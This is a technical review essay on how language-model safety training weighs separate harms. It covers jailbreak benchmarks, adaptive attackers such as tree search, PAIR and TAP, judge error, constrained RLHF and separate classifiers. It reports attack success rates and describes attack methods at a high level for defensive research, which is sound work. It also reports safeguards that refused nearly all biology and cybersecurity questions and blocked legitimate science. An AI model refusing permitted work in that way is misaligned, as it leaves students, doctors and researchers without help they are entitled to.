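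Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised success rates about equally for both attacks. To support this, the limitations section reports a gap of exactly zero between the two Fable models under tree search, once unanswered attempts are excluded. But the study's table lists tree search success rates of 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1. The rates under persuasion differ much more, at 0.69% and 9.50%, so a real change in the model still seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

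The same calculation shows how much refusals can affect success rates. Opus 4.8 answered 91.0% of the attempts, Fable 5.1 answered 76.4%, and Fable 5 answered 56.1%. Under tree search, Fable 5's success rate was well below Opus 4.8's across all attempts (5.02% versus 8.52%), but nearly the same among answered attempts (9.74% versus 10.13%).

Separate safeguards probably caused some of the missing answers. In the system card for Fable 5, its report on the model's testing, Anthropic says it added safeguards to block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's explanation that these safeguards are separate AI systems, which stop the main model from responding. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

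These safeguards are a simpler explanation for Fable 5's near-zero cybersecurity rate than anything about its reward. If a separate classifier blocks a request, the test can't show how the model itself would have answered. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports that the updated safeguards blocked fewer acceptable requests than Fable 5's did at launch, which fits the rise in the share of attempts answered. Franco does not report that share for each category, so readers can't tell from the published figures how much of the result for any one harm comes from the model's robustness and how much from the safeguards.

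OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. In a separate overview, OpenAI also describes Astra as safer when users ask an AI agent to help plan a violent attack or commit fraud. The cybersecurity gain may reflect extra effort on that harm, and it doesn't show how Astra compares on insults, personal data or copyright.

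In Anthropic's tests of child safety, bias and compliance with its usage policy, Claude Opus 5 performed comparably to Opus 4.8, with high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests. In Franco's study, however, tree search succeeded against Opus 4.8 on almost a fifth of the child-safety requests. A model can therefore do well on single requests and still be seriously vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

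### Plain requests and disguised ones

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, by Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), measures this difference directly. It includes close equivalents of all four harms in the invented example. The researchers sent eight open models 24 requests for each of 11 hazards, first in plain form and then disguised by 11 attacks. The table shows the share of responses that the judge labeled unsafe.

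| Hazard | Plain requests | Under attack | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |

With plain requests, the models were nearly five times as likely to fail on hate as on weapons, but the difference almost disappeared under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that models refuse weapons requests more reliably than other harmful requests when they recognise them, so attacks that disguise requests can weaken refusals most in this category.

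Judging errors could also explain part of the convergence. Disguised requests often produce answers in unusual formats, which are harder to assess. If the judge wrongly flags a similar share of these answers for every hazard, the rates will move closer together even if the models' behaviour doesn't.

On a sample of answers with human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because every measured rate would then be at least 37.9%, and the highest in the table is 22.66%. The judge must flag a smaller share of safe answers on the benchmark than on the sample, but nobody knows how much smaller, or whether the share differs between hazards.

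The judging rules also differ slightly. For hate, weapons and intellectual property, an answer counts as unsafe if it gives real help or treats the harm as acceptable, while for privacy it counts as unsafe only if it gives real help.

The choice of requests also limits the comparison. Maple and colleagues kept only requests that had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of 12 models, and favoured those that most of the models had answered safely. This probably makes the hazards look more alike than they would in ordinary use. The low rate for plain weapons requests is based on only seven unsafe answers out of 192.

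*LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides harms much more finely, with 630 questions about 76 types of crime taken mainly from Californian law. It groups the crimes by whether the victim is a person, property, society or an animal. The researchers used up to ten attacks on 16 older models, including GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5, and a judge graded each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5.

Tseng and colleagues conclude in their abstract that models are more vulnerable on crimes against society than on crimes against individuals, but their detailed results are less consistent. Gemini models did worst on property crimes under most attacks, and most of the open models did better on crimes against society than on crimes against people or property.

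Strong attacks again reduced the differences. PAIR and TAP brought nearly all the GPT and Gemini models to an average of at least 4.5 out of 5 in all four groups. When an attack almost always works, its success rate can't show which harm was easier to elicit. The effort measure in *Risk Under Pressure* is more useful here because it distinguishes a request that succeeds on the first attempt from one that takes ten.

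Both benchmarks compare models from different developers, whose rewards and training data differ in many ways, so they can show that a gap exists but can't isolate the effect of merging harms.

### Competing explanations

Some harms may be harder than others to elicit from any model. *ECHO*, a 2026 paper on an automated attack, argues this from results on five models. It reports that attacks on every model succeeded most often for cybercrime and chemical and biological harm, and least often for harassment. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) also found harassment the hardest category on all seven of its models, with misinformation and cybercrime the easiest on average.

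This order matches the one for Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, where harassment was the hardest category to break and cybercrime the easiest. The fivefold range is weak evidence against the pooled reward, because models with quite different training show a similar pattern. The changes during training are better evidence, because each category's general difficulty was the same before and after training.

Part of this difficulty may come from the attack, because *ECHO* searches for prompts using a harmfulness score that favours detailed instructions. Cybercrime requests often call for such instructions, but an insult can do all its intended harm in a few words.

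The order also varies. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports almost the reverse for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with success rates of 75% for harassment, 12% for weapons and 2% for violence. It used only 20 requests across six categories, with each request repeated ten times, so one unusual request could change a category's rate a great deal. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), cybercrime was the easiest category to elicit from the first three generations of Google's Gemma models. Its success rate reached 83.3% in the third generation and fell to 1.9% in the fourth, while another category stayed at 52.8%.

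In the invented example, toxicity is by far the easiest harm to elicit and weapons the hardest. This order matches the results for GPT-5.4 but not those for the models in *ECHO*. Against those models, an attacker with equal weights would probably neglect insults and concentrate on cybercrime or chemical weapons. Developers therefore can't assume that a plain sum will draw the attacker towards mild harms, and need to measure the success rates for their own model.

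Researchers most often attribute these differences to how much training data covers each harm. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a finding that safety datasets can contain more than three times as many examples of some harms as of others, and suggest that harassment is well protected because the data includes many examples of it. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* explains its opposite result in the same way, suggesting that violence and weapons get more training than harassment. Neither paper measured what its target model had been trained on. Without such measurements, the explanation is weak because it fits both results.

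Tseng and colleagues offer some indirect support. Questions about crimes that earlier benchmarks left out, such as human trafficking and embezzlement, generally led to higher harm scores than questions about crimes those benchmarks covered. Developers may have trained against the familiar crimes more thoroughly. But the new questions may also be less obviously harmful, since a student or lawyer could ask some of them for a legitimate reason.

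Judges differ greatly in strictness. In Franco's study, the strictest judge confirmed harm in 20.0% of the answers it reviewed, and the most lenient in 66.5%. If one vote had been enough for a harmful verdict, Opus 4.8 would have had the highest attack success rate, at 10.39%, compared with 9.91% for Fable 5.1. If all five votes had been required, the rate would have been 1.37% for Opus 4.8 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was the most robust model at every threshold.

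Tseng and colleagues regraded answers with three other judges and got similar rankings of attacks and crime groups. The agreement makes it less likely that one judge's quirks produced the results, although all four could share a bias, such as treating technical detail as a sign of harm.

A model can also appear robust because it can't decode a disguised request, and so gives a harmless answer whatever its safety training. Tseng and colleagues checked for this in Gemma-2B, the smallest model they tested and one of the most resistant. It refused between 62.9% and 92.4% of the time, depending on the attack, and its harmful answers were about as specific as those of larger models. So its low scores came mainly from refusals.

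Ability is unlikely to explain the changes in Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, because the model is the same size as before and its mathematics and programming scores moved by only a few points. The attacker and the judge also stayed the same. The remaining possible explanations are the pooled verdict, the penalty for refusing, the choice of requests, and the mix of harms among them, all of which the safety training changed at once.

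### The missing comparison

To isolate the effect of the merging rule, researchers would have to train several copies of one model with the same requests, judges and amount of computation, changing only how the scores combine. In the clearest version, one copy could give weapons ten times the weight of toxicity, and another could do the opposite. If the merging rule drives robustness, each copy should be better at resisting the harm with the larger weight. If both copies resisted toxicity better, the more likely cause would be the difficulty of the harms or the training examples.

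The experiment would need two stages, because the rule can affect the defender directly or through the attacker. In the first stage, every copy would train on the same fixed set of attacks, so the mix of harms couldn't change. In the second, each copy would face its own attacker, which could pursue whatever its weights rewarded. Any additional difference in the second stage would probably come from the attacker's choices.

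A third pair of runs could keep the weights equal and change the number of examples instead. This would show whether ten times the weight has the same effect as ten times the examples.

The test would need attacks that none of the copies had trained on and judges that had not supplied the reward. People would have to label a sample of answers for each harm to show how judge error differs between harms. Like the transfer experiment proposed earlier, the test would also need harmless requests related to each harm and, for copyright and personal data, material that the starting model can recite.

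Rare harms would require many more attempts to test. The usual calculation for comparing two rates gives about 80 independent attempts on each copy for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in toxicity from 40% to 20%, and about 4,700 for the same chance of detecting a fall in weapons failures from 1% to 0.5%. Each rule would also need several training runs, since results can differ widely between random seeds, as they did for Bullwinkel and colleagues.

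A smaller experiment could start from the recipe for Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, because Qwen3Guard already labels the kind of harm in each unsafe answer. Lowering the −10 limit for weapons alone might have little effect. The training method, GSPO, compares answers to the same request, as GRPO does, so much of the extra penalty would cancel out. The researchers would have to apply the extra weight for weapons after that comparison, then report the attack success rate for each kind of harm instead of one pooled safety score.

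## Separate limits, worst-category training and separate safeguards

Developers can give each harm a limit instead of a weight, such as at most one success per thousand attacks in the weapons category. They then train the model to be as helpful as possible within those limits. An influential early version used a single limit for all harms.

### One limit for every harm

Many developers train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training raises the chatbot's predicted score. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked people to compare each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. A reward model learned from the first comparison and a separate cost model from the second. The cost model aims to give harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones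 a negative cost. The goal was:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average cost ≤ limit

Training pursues both parts at once by setting each answer's reward to its helpfulness minus λ times its cost. The penalty weight λ, a *Lagrange multiplier*, rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

After three rounds, people labelled 2.45% of answers harmful, down from 53.08%, and also rated the answers as more helpful. The limit doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the second and third rounds also added prompts from human red teaming. In a more informative comparison within the first round, the researchers tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. None balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier, according to GPT-4's judgements.

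Safe RLHF separates helpfulness from harm, but its cost model still combines the different harms into one number. Its annotators used the same all-or-nothing safety label as BeaverTails. The limit also applies to the average cost, so safe answers can offset harmful ones. For example, one answer with a cost of 6 and two with costs of −3 have an average cost of zero, which was within the first round's limit.

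### One limit for each harm

The natural extension gives each harm k its own cost cₖ, limit dₖ and multiplier λₖ. If cₖ is 1 when an attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, its average is an attack success rate and the limit is a maximum rate. The goal and the training reward become:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average cₖ ≤ dₖ for every k

reward = helpfulness − λ₁c₁ − λ₂c₂ − λ₃c₃ − λ₄c₄

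After each batch, every multiplier changes according to how far its harm is from its limit:

new λₖ = the larger of 0 and λₖ + η × (average cₖ − dₖ)

Here η is the step size. The table shows one update for the invented success rates, with invented limits and every multiplier starting at 1. The fourth column uses the rule as written, with η = 10. The last column first divides each excess by its limit and uses η = 0.1.

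| Harm | Measured rate | Limit | New multiplier | New multiplier, relative excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 40% | 5% | 4.50 | 1.7 |
| Privacy | 10% | 1% | 1.90 | 1.9 |
| Copyright | 5% | 1% | 1.40 | 1.4 |
| Weapons | 1% | 0.1% | 1.09 | 1.9 |

The weapons rate is ten times its limit, but the plain rule hardly changes the weapons multiplier because the excess is only 0.9 percentage points. At that rate, it would take more than 500 updates to reach 50, the severity weight in the earlier examples. Measuring the excess relative to the limit makes the weapons multiplier rise as fast as the privacy multiplier. Both columns use the same limits, so the choice affects how quickly training responds to each harm, not what counts as acceptable.

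If toxicity then fell to 3%, below its limit, its multiplier would drop from 4.50 to 4.30 under the plain rule, and training could put more weight on the other harms. But the model and the multipliers can also oscillate, because a high multiplier pushes failures below the limit, the multiplier then falls, and the failures return. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) reviews several ways of avoiding this. It describes as an open question how to guarantee that the final model, the version developers would release, has settled.

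The multipliers are still weights, but the limits determine them. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) call the multiplier a "shadow price for harmfulness" in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. It measures how much helpfulness developers give up per unit of tightening when they make a limit slightly stricter. Suppose the weapons multiplier settles at 200 and the toxicity multiplier at 2. Tightening the weapons limit by 0.1 percentage points would then lower average helpfulness by about 0.2 units, while tightening the toxicity limit by the same amount would lower it by about 0.002. Developers who keep both limits therefore weight weapons harm 100 times as heavily as toxicity, whether or not they would have chosen that ratio.

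Separate limits move the value judgement from the weights to the limits. People can discuss a maximum failure rate more easily than a weight of 50, and they can set one for weapons without deciding how many insults equal one set of weapons instructions. But someone still has to justify choosing 0.1% rather than 1%, and specify which attacks the percentage covers. A limit of 0.1% is much easier to meet on ordinary requests than on prompts from a trained attacker.

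Group normalisation causes trouble here too. When a group of attempts concerns one harm and nothing else affects the reward, a multiplier cancels out just as a fixed weight does. When the reward combines several scores, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that changing one multiplier also changes the effect of the others. If training adds up the scores before normalising them, the effective multiplier is:

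effective λₖ = λₖ × (standard deviation of cₖ) ÷ (standard deviation of the total)

For example, suppose a judge checks every answer in a large group for both toxicity and weapons, and the two harms occur independently at the invented rates. With both multipliers at 1 and no other scores, the effective multipliers are 0.98 for toxicity and 0.20 for weapons. If training raises the weapons multiplier to 10, the spread of the total increases, so the effective multiplier rises to 0.90 for weapons and falls to 0.44 for toxicity. This cuts the pressure on toxicity by more than half, even though toxicity may still be far over its limit.

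Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise each score separately before applying the multipliers, the same order as in GDPO. They report that models trained this way stayed closer to their limits in a grid game, a driving simulation and mathematical reasoning. In the grid game, for example, an agent had to reach a goal while limiting contact with lava and low battery to 1% each. These tests involve several limits at once, but none involves toxicity, weapons, copyright or privacy.

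### How many attempts a limit requires

To enforce a limit, developers must be able to tell whether the model is meeting it. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result can't rule out with 95% confidence:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Developers therefore need about 300 attempts with no failures to support a limit of 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. With one failure, they need about 470 and 4,700.

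A test this small would also reject many models that meet the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 attempts without a failure. Even a model with a rate of 0.1% would fail at least once about a quarter of the time.

If developers test four harms and each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, they could require 98.75% confidence for each harm, which takes about 440 clean attempts for a 1% limit and 4,400 for a 0.1% limit.

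The judge's mistakes add to the work of testing. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the judge would flag about 150 of 3,000 attempts even if the model never failed, and people would have to check every one. Missed failures are harder to deal with, because nobody reviews the answers that the judge passed. If the judge catches only 60% of real copyright failures, as in the earlier example, 300 clean results support a limit of 1.7% rather than 1%.

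The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but trained attackers tend to repeat themselves, as Tava found. Three thousand near-copies of one attack give strong evidence about that attack but very little about others.

During training, the multiplier is updated from much smaller samples. If the weapons rate is exactly at its 0.1% limit, 90% of batches with 100 weapons attempts will contain no failures, and the multiplier will fall slightly after each of them. A batch with one failure will have a rate of 1%, ten times the limit. Dai and colleagues used a moving average of the cost instead of each batch's cost alone. Averaging over more batches reduces the noise but delays the response when an attacker finds a new attack.

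### Attackers who adapt

A limit on average harm applies to a particular set of prompts, and an attacker can choose others. Suppose a model has an average failure rate of 0.1% across 10,000 test prompts. It might fail every time on ten prompts and never on the rest, so anyone who finds one of the ten can succeed whenever they like. Or it might have a 0.1% chance of failing on each prompt, so an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

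Adversarial training helps by checking the limit against fresh attacks. When the attacker finds a working prompt, the measured rate rises, the multiplier increases, and the defender learns to resist. However, the limit covers only what this attacker finds. If the attacker stops trying to elicit weapons advice because insults are easier, the weapons rate will seem under control. Separate limits therefore need steady attempts at every harm, and the developers have to assign these attempts instead of letting the attacker choose which harms to target.

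Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a safety test that can reject the trained model. They split the prompts into two sets and train on the first with a deliberately pessimistic limit:

average cost + K × (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ limit

K depends on the confidence required and the number of samples. The researchers then run the model on the second set and calculate an upper bound on its average cost. If the bound is too high, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The prompts in this test were not used in training, so the model can't pass by fitting them. The researchers tried the procedure on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that it produced safe models with high probability.

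The method has one cost for all harms, and a version with a limit for each harm would need a separate test for each. Rare failures would also need a different formula, because Chittepu and colleagues base their main bound on Student's t-test, which suits the continuous scores from a cost model. If developers applied it to yes-or-no results, 300 clean attempts would have a standard deviation of zero, and the bound would be zero instead of 1%. The researchers also describe Hoeffding's inequality, which avoids this mistake but would need about 15,000 clean attempts to support a 1% limit. For yes-or-no results, the 3 ÷ n calculation would need only 300.

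Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

objective = average helpfulness − λ × max(0, average cost − limit)

If helpfulness scores lie between 0 and R, a penalty weight λ of at least R ÷ ε guarantees that the best solution exceeds the limit by no more than ε. With scores between 0 and 1 and an allowed excess of 0.1 percentage points, λ must be at least 1,000. This removes the oscillating multiplier, but the guarantee assumes that training finds the best solution. In practice, the researchers used a moderate λ and did not calculate the value the theorem requires.

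They also criticise Safe RLHF's cost model for reacting to alarming words, since it gave a high cost to an answer telling a novelist that a character without a lockpick should call a locksmith. Their replacement learns directly from safe and unsafe labels. Better scoring makes any limit more meaningful, but this limit still applies to the average across answers. Pandit and colleagues considered limiting every individual answer but rejected the idea because training would then depend on the single worst violation.

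Both variants make a limit on average harm more reliable for a given set of prompts and a given cost model. Neither guarantee holds if an attacker uses prompts outside that set.

### Training on the worst category

Developers who don't want to set limits can train on whichever harm currently has the highest failure rate. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) expresses this as:

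minimise, over models, the maximum over q of q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + q₃L₃ + q₄L₄

Each L is the average loss for one group of examples, and the shares q add up to 1. For a fixed model, the maximum is reached when the group with the highest loss has the whole share. Training is more stable when the shares change gradually. One common rule multiplies each share by e^(ηL), then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

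If the invented success rates are used as losses, with equal starting shares and η = 5, the first update raises toxicity's share to 65% and leaves privacy with 14%, copyright with 11% and weapons with 9%. If the rates stayed the same, the second update would raise toxicity's share to 91%. As toxicity's loss fell, its share would grow more slowly, and the other harms would start to catch up once their losses were higher than toxicity's.

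Group DRO aims to reduce the highest loss instead of the sum, so the losses must be comparable, and the scale chosen determines which harm training prioritizes. Toxicity has the highest raw success rate, but weapons ranks highest when the rates are multiplied by the severity weights. Dividing each rate by its limit in the earlier table gives 8 for toxicity, 5 for copyright, and 10 for both privacy and weapons, which tie for worst.

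*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined this approach with GRPO. It grouped mathematics problems by how often the model had recently solved them, and gave more weight to groups with high average loss. Using the average rather than the total kept common groups from dominating, and a further correction helped rare groups compete for weight. This would matter for a harm category such as weapons, which might have few examples in a mixed dataset.

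The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 9% to 13% higher than with ordinary GRPO, for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. But the groups were based on difficulty rather than subject, so a problem moved to an easier group when the model learned to solve it. A weapons request stays in the weapons category however well the model handles it, so these results don't show whether the method would make protection more even across different kinds of harm.

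A second version kept the weights fixed and redistributed attempts among the groups to make the updates less noisy. According to the researchers' analysis, the best number of attempts for each group is proportional to the square root of its variance. For pass-or-fail attacks at the invented rates, this rule would give toxicity 44% of the attempts and weapons only 9%. It uses computation efficiently to reduce noise, but it would be a poor way to search for rare failures.

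Worst-category training can also keep targeting a category that it can't improve. With the invented judges, false alarms would keep the measured rates for toxicity, privacy and weapons at 5% even if training eliminated every real failure, while copyright's true rate of 5% would be measured as 3%. Training would hardly address copyright because it would always look like the least urgent problem. In one of the comparisons described earlier, image classifiers trained on the maximum loss showed a related weakness and did worse than those trained on the average.

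A limit that can't be met causes similar trouble. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a weapons limit of 0.1%, the multiplier in the worked example would keep rising by at least 0.49 at every update until the model started refusing harmless requests. Girgis and colleagues rescale the multipliers so that they and the weight on helpfulness add up to 1. This stops the multipliers from growing forever, but one impossible limit can still leave almost no weight for helpfulness and the other limits.

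Developers could subtract each category's estimated false-alarm rate before comparing them, or compare each rate with the best rate achieved by a model trained only on that category. They could also cap any category's share at, say, half of the training and guarantee the others at least 10% each. A cap is cruder but doesn't require good error estimates. It partly brings back fixed weights, since someone has to choose the cap and the minimum.

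### Seven reward models instead of one

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct published comparison between separate and merged harm scores. Its method, DR-IRL, has a separate reward model for each of seven kinds of harm: insults, discrimination, crime, physical harm, mental health, privacy and property, and ethics. It has no category for copyright and none specifically for weapons.

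For each kind of harm, Cheng and colleagues took 1,000 harmful requests and had a language model write brief reasoning followed by a refusal. They used equal numbers to avoid datasets dominated by common hazards. They then applied *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. Each reward model learned to score the example refusals above the answers the model would otherwise give.

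The next stage trained the chatbot with GRPO, using the reward model for the relevant category. It also multiplied each advantage by a difficulty score, which was higher when the chatbot's answer differed more from the example refusal. Because the multiplication came after normalisation, the score did not cancel out. (The paper is inconsistent about its meaning, describing a high score as a sign of an easy request in one place and of a hard one in another.)

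The table compares using seven reward models with using just one, for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. StrongReject is a test made up of harmful requests disguised by two kinds of jailbreak. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

| Measure | Seven reward models | One reward model |
|---|---|---|
| StrongReject score | 0.9361 | 0.9182 |
| Refusals of toxic prompts from WildChat | 74.21% | 71.48% |
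| Refusals of stereotype prompts | 98.87% | 96.25% |
| Training time in GPU-hours | about 120 | about 100 |

The separate reward models did better on every safety result but used about 20% more computation. The gains are small, and the comparison includes no measure of variation between training runs. Ordinary GRPO, trained on a different dataset, scored 0.8105 on StrongReject. The full method scored 0.126 higher, but using seven reward models instead of one accounts for only 0.018 of that. Most of the rest probably comes from the balanced examples, the way the reward models were trained and the difficulty score.

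Cheng and colleagues also don't report refusal rates by category for the version with a single reward model, which is the result that would matter most here. They report these rates for DR-IRL and four alternatives, and DR-IRL did better than or about as well as the alternatives in all seven categories. The separate models may have strengthened the weakest categories, or they may have improved all seven equally. The main safety scores also reward refusals, with no matching measure of how often the model refused harmless requests that looked dangerous.

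Resistance to attack was also uneven. Training barely raised the refusal rate for one jailbreak method, from 56% to 59%, but raised it from 57% to 97% for another and from 26% to 65% for a third. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which of the first two was GCG and which was AutoDAN, another automated attack.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method would need more resources as categories are added, and suggest sharing most of one model across the categories, with a small separate output for each. Their examples were also partly synthetic, so the reward models may have missed unusual attacks.

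### Several limits inside one model

Separate limits can also apply to a model's internal activations while it writes. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, treat safety as a region with flat sides. An activation is inside the region only if it meets every one of these conditions:

φₖ · z ≤ ξₖ for every k

Here z is a processed version of the activation, φₖ is a direction and ξₖ is a threshold. If any condition fails, the method looks for the smallest change to the activation that meets all the conditions, and the model continues from the changed activation. Training needs only safe and unsafe labels, not categories of harm.

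Some of the learned conditions nevertheless responded to particular subjects. In one test on text about child abuse, different conditions responded most strongly to kidnapping, sexual content and bullying. This suggests that a method trained with a single safe-or-unsafe label can still treat harms differently if it has several separate conditions to learn.

The table gives the average attack success rate over nine attack methods.

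| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed. For each model, the researchers trained on examples from its three most effective attacks and tested on all nine, so the results include attacks not used in training. But Ministral often produced incoherent text when attacked, which makes its low rate less impressive. The averages also pool the different harms, so they don't show whether the separate conditions made protection more even.

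In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) learned a separate set of conditions for each of the 14 BeaverTails categories, so developers could make one category stricter without changing the others. Two conditions were enough for 12 of the categories in a model with 9 billion parameters, and accuracy was 98.4% for privacy, 96.7% for hate speech and 99.0% for the category that combines drugs and weapons. The researchers tested only whether the conditions classified existing examples correctly, and left attacks to future work.

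*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies several thresholds to finished answers. Its filter checks each answer's scores in order of priority, and the first score over its threshold determines what the filter does, such as refusing or trying again. In the paper's introductory example, the limits apply to how often the filter intervenes. If developers can accept refusals in 2% of conversations, the procedure finds the strictest threshold that keeps refusals within 2%.

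A test of the method used one score for violent crime, weapons and self-harm, another for non-violent crime, defamation and privacy, and a third for uncertainty. The method kept each measured risk close to its target. The guarantee depends on new conversations resembling the sample used to set the thresholds, and an attacker can write conversations that don't.

### Taking a harm out of the sum

Some harms may need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the shared training signal. Weapons, copyright and personal data are good candidates because each has a feature that a specialised system can use.

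For weapons, developers can run a separate classifier on the conversation and block answers that seem dangerous. Anthropic did this for high-risk biology and cybersecurity work in Claude Fable 5. Developers can train the classifier on weapons attacks alone, so toxicity examples can't crowd out those attacks in the training data. They can also update it without retraining the chatbot.

The main drawback is that the classifier also blocks conversations about legitimate science. Suppose the user seeks help with a weapon in one conversation in 10,000, and the classifier catches 99% of these but also flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would stop 99 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Most of the people affected would probably be students, doctors and researchers, because their questions most resemble dangerous requests. Fable 5's refusals in Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity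 tests show how large the effect can be.

A second layer helps most when it fails on different attacks from the first. If the chatbot fails on 1% of attacks and the classifier misses 5%, only 0.05% would get through both if their errors were independent. If every attack that gets past the chatbot also gets past the classifier, the rate would be 1%. A classifier that sees one exchange at a time may also miss a harmful project split into innocent-looking questions. No separate classifier offers protection when people download a model's weights, because they can run the model without it.

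For copyright, a filter can compare each answer with an index of protected books, articles and code, and block it when a long enough passage matches. The filter works whether the user asked innocently or used an elaborate attack, so it suits regurgitation better than general refusal training does. It also avoids training the defender to refuse requests about literature too broadly.

The filter needs copies of the texts, though, and information about which ones are in the public domain or licensed. It also needs a threshold for how many consecutive copied words to block. DeepMind's 13-word test for copied text would block many ordinary quotations and stock phrases. A 100-word threshold would avoid most of these but would allow any 90-word extract. A user could then get an entire 80,000-word novel in about 890 answers, so the filter would also have to keep track of each user's earlier conversations.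 Small changes in wording can defeat exact matching, and no text filter would catch every time a model copies a book's characters and plot. Checking text before the user sees it also adds some delay.

Privacy measures can start earlier, with the training data. Developers can delete phone numbers and addresses so that a model can't memorise them, or remove duplicate documents, since models are more likely to memorise repeated text. But deleting every phone number would also remove useful public ones, such as the helplines that DeepMind's chatbot recited.

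*Differential privacy* offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. In its simplest form, for any possible outcome:

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 1, including a record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, while at ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000. If one record is one document, the ε for a phone number that appears in 20 documents is 20 times as large. The noise also makes the model less accurate, and the guarantee has to be part of training from the start.

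None of these measures covers personal data the model encounters later, for example in a web search or a document a user uploads. They also don't stop a model from helping someone find or monitor another person. Developers would still need training or a separate filter for those cases.

Removing some harms from the sum doesn't balance the ones that remain. In the invented example, toxicity supplies 71% of the attacker's reward when all harms have equal weights. Removing weapons and copyright raises toxicity's share to 80%, with privacy supplying the other 20%.

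The weapons classifier can also hide a weakness in the chatbot. If the attacker faces both together during training, it succeeds even less often, so the chatbot has fewer successful attacks to learn from. Developers could train the chatbot without the classifier, then test it with and without the classifier. Testing without it would show how much harm the chatbot could do if the classifier failed, and testing with it would show what users can actually get from the system.
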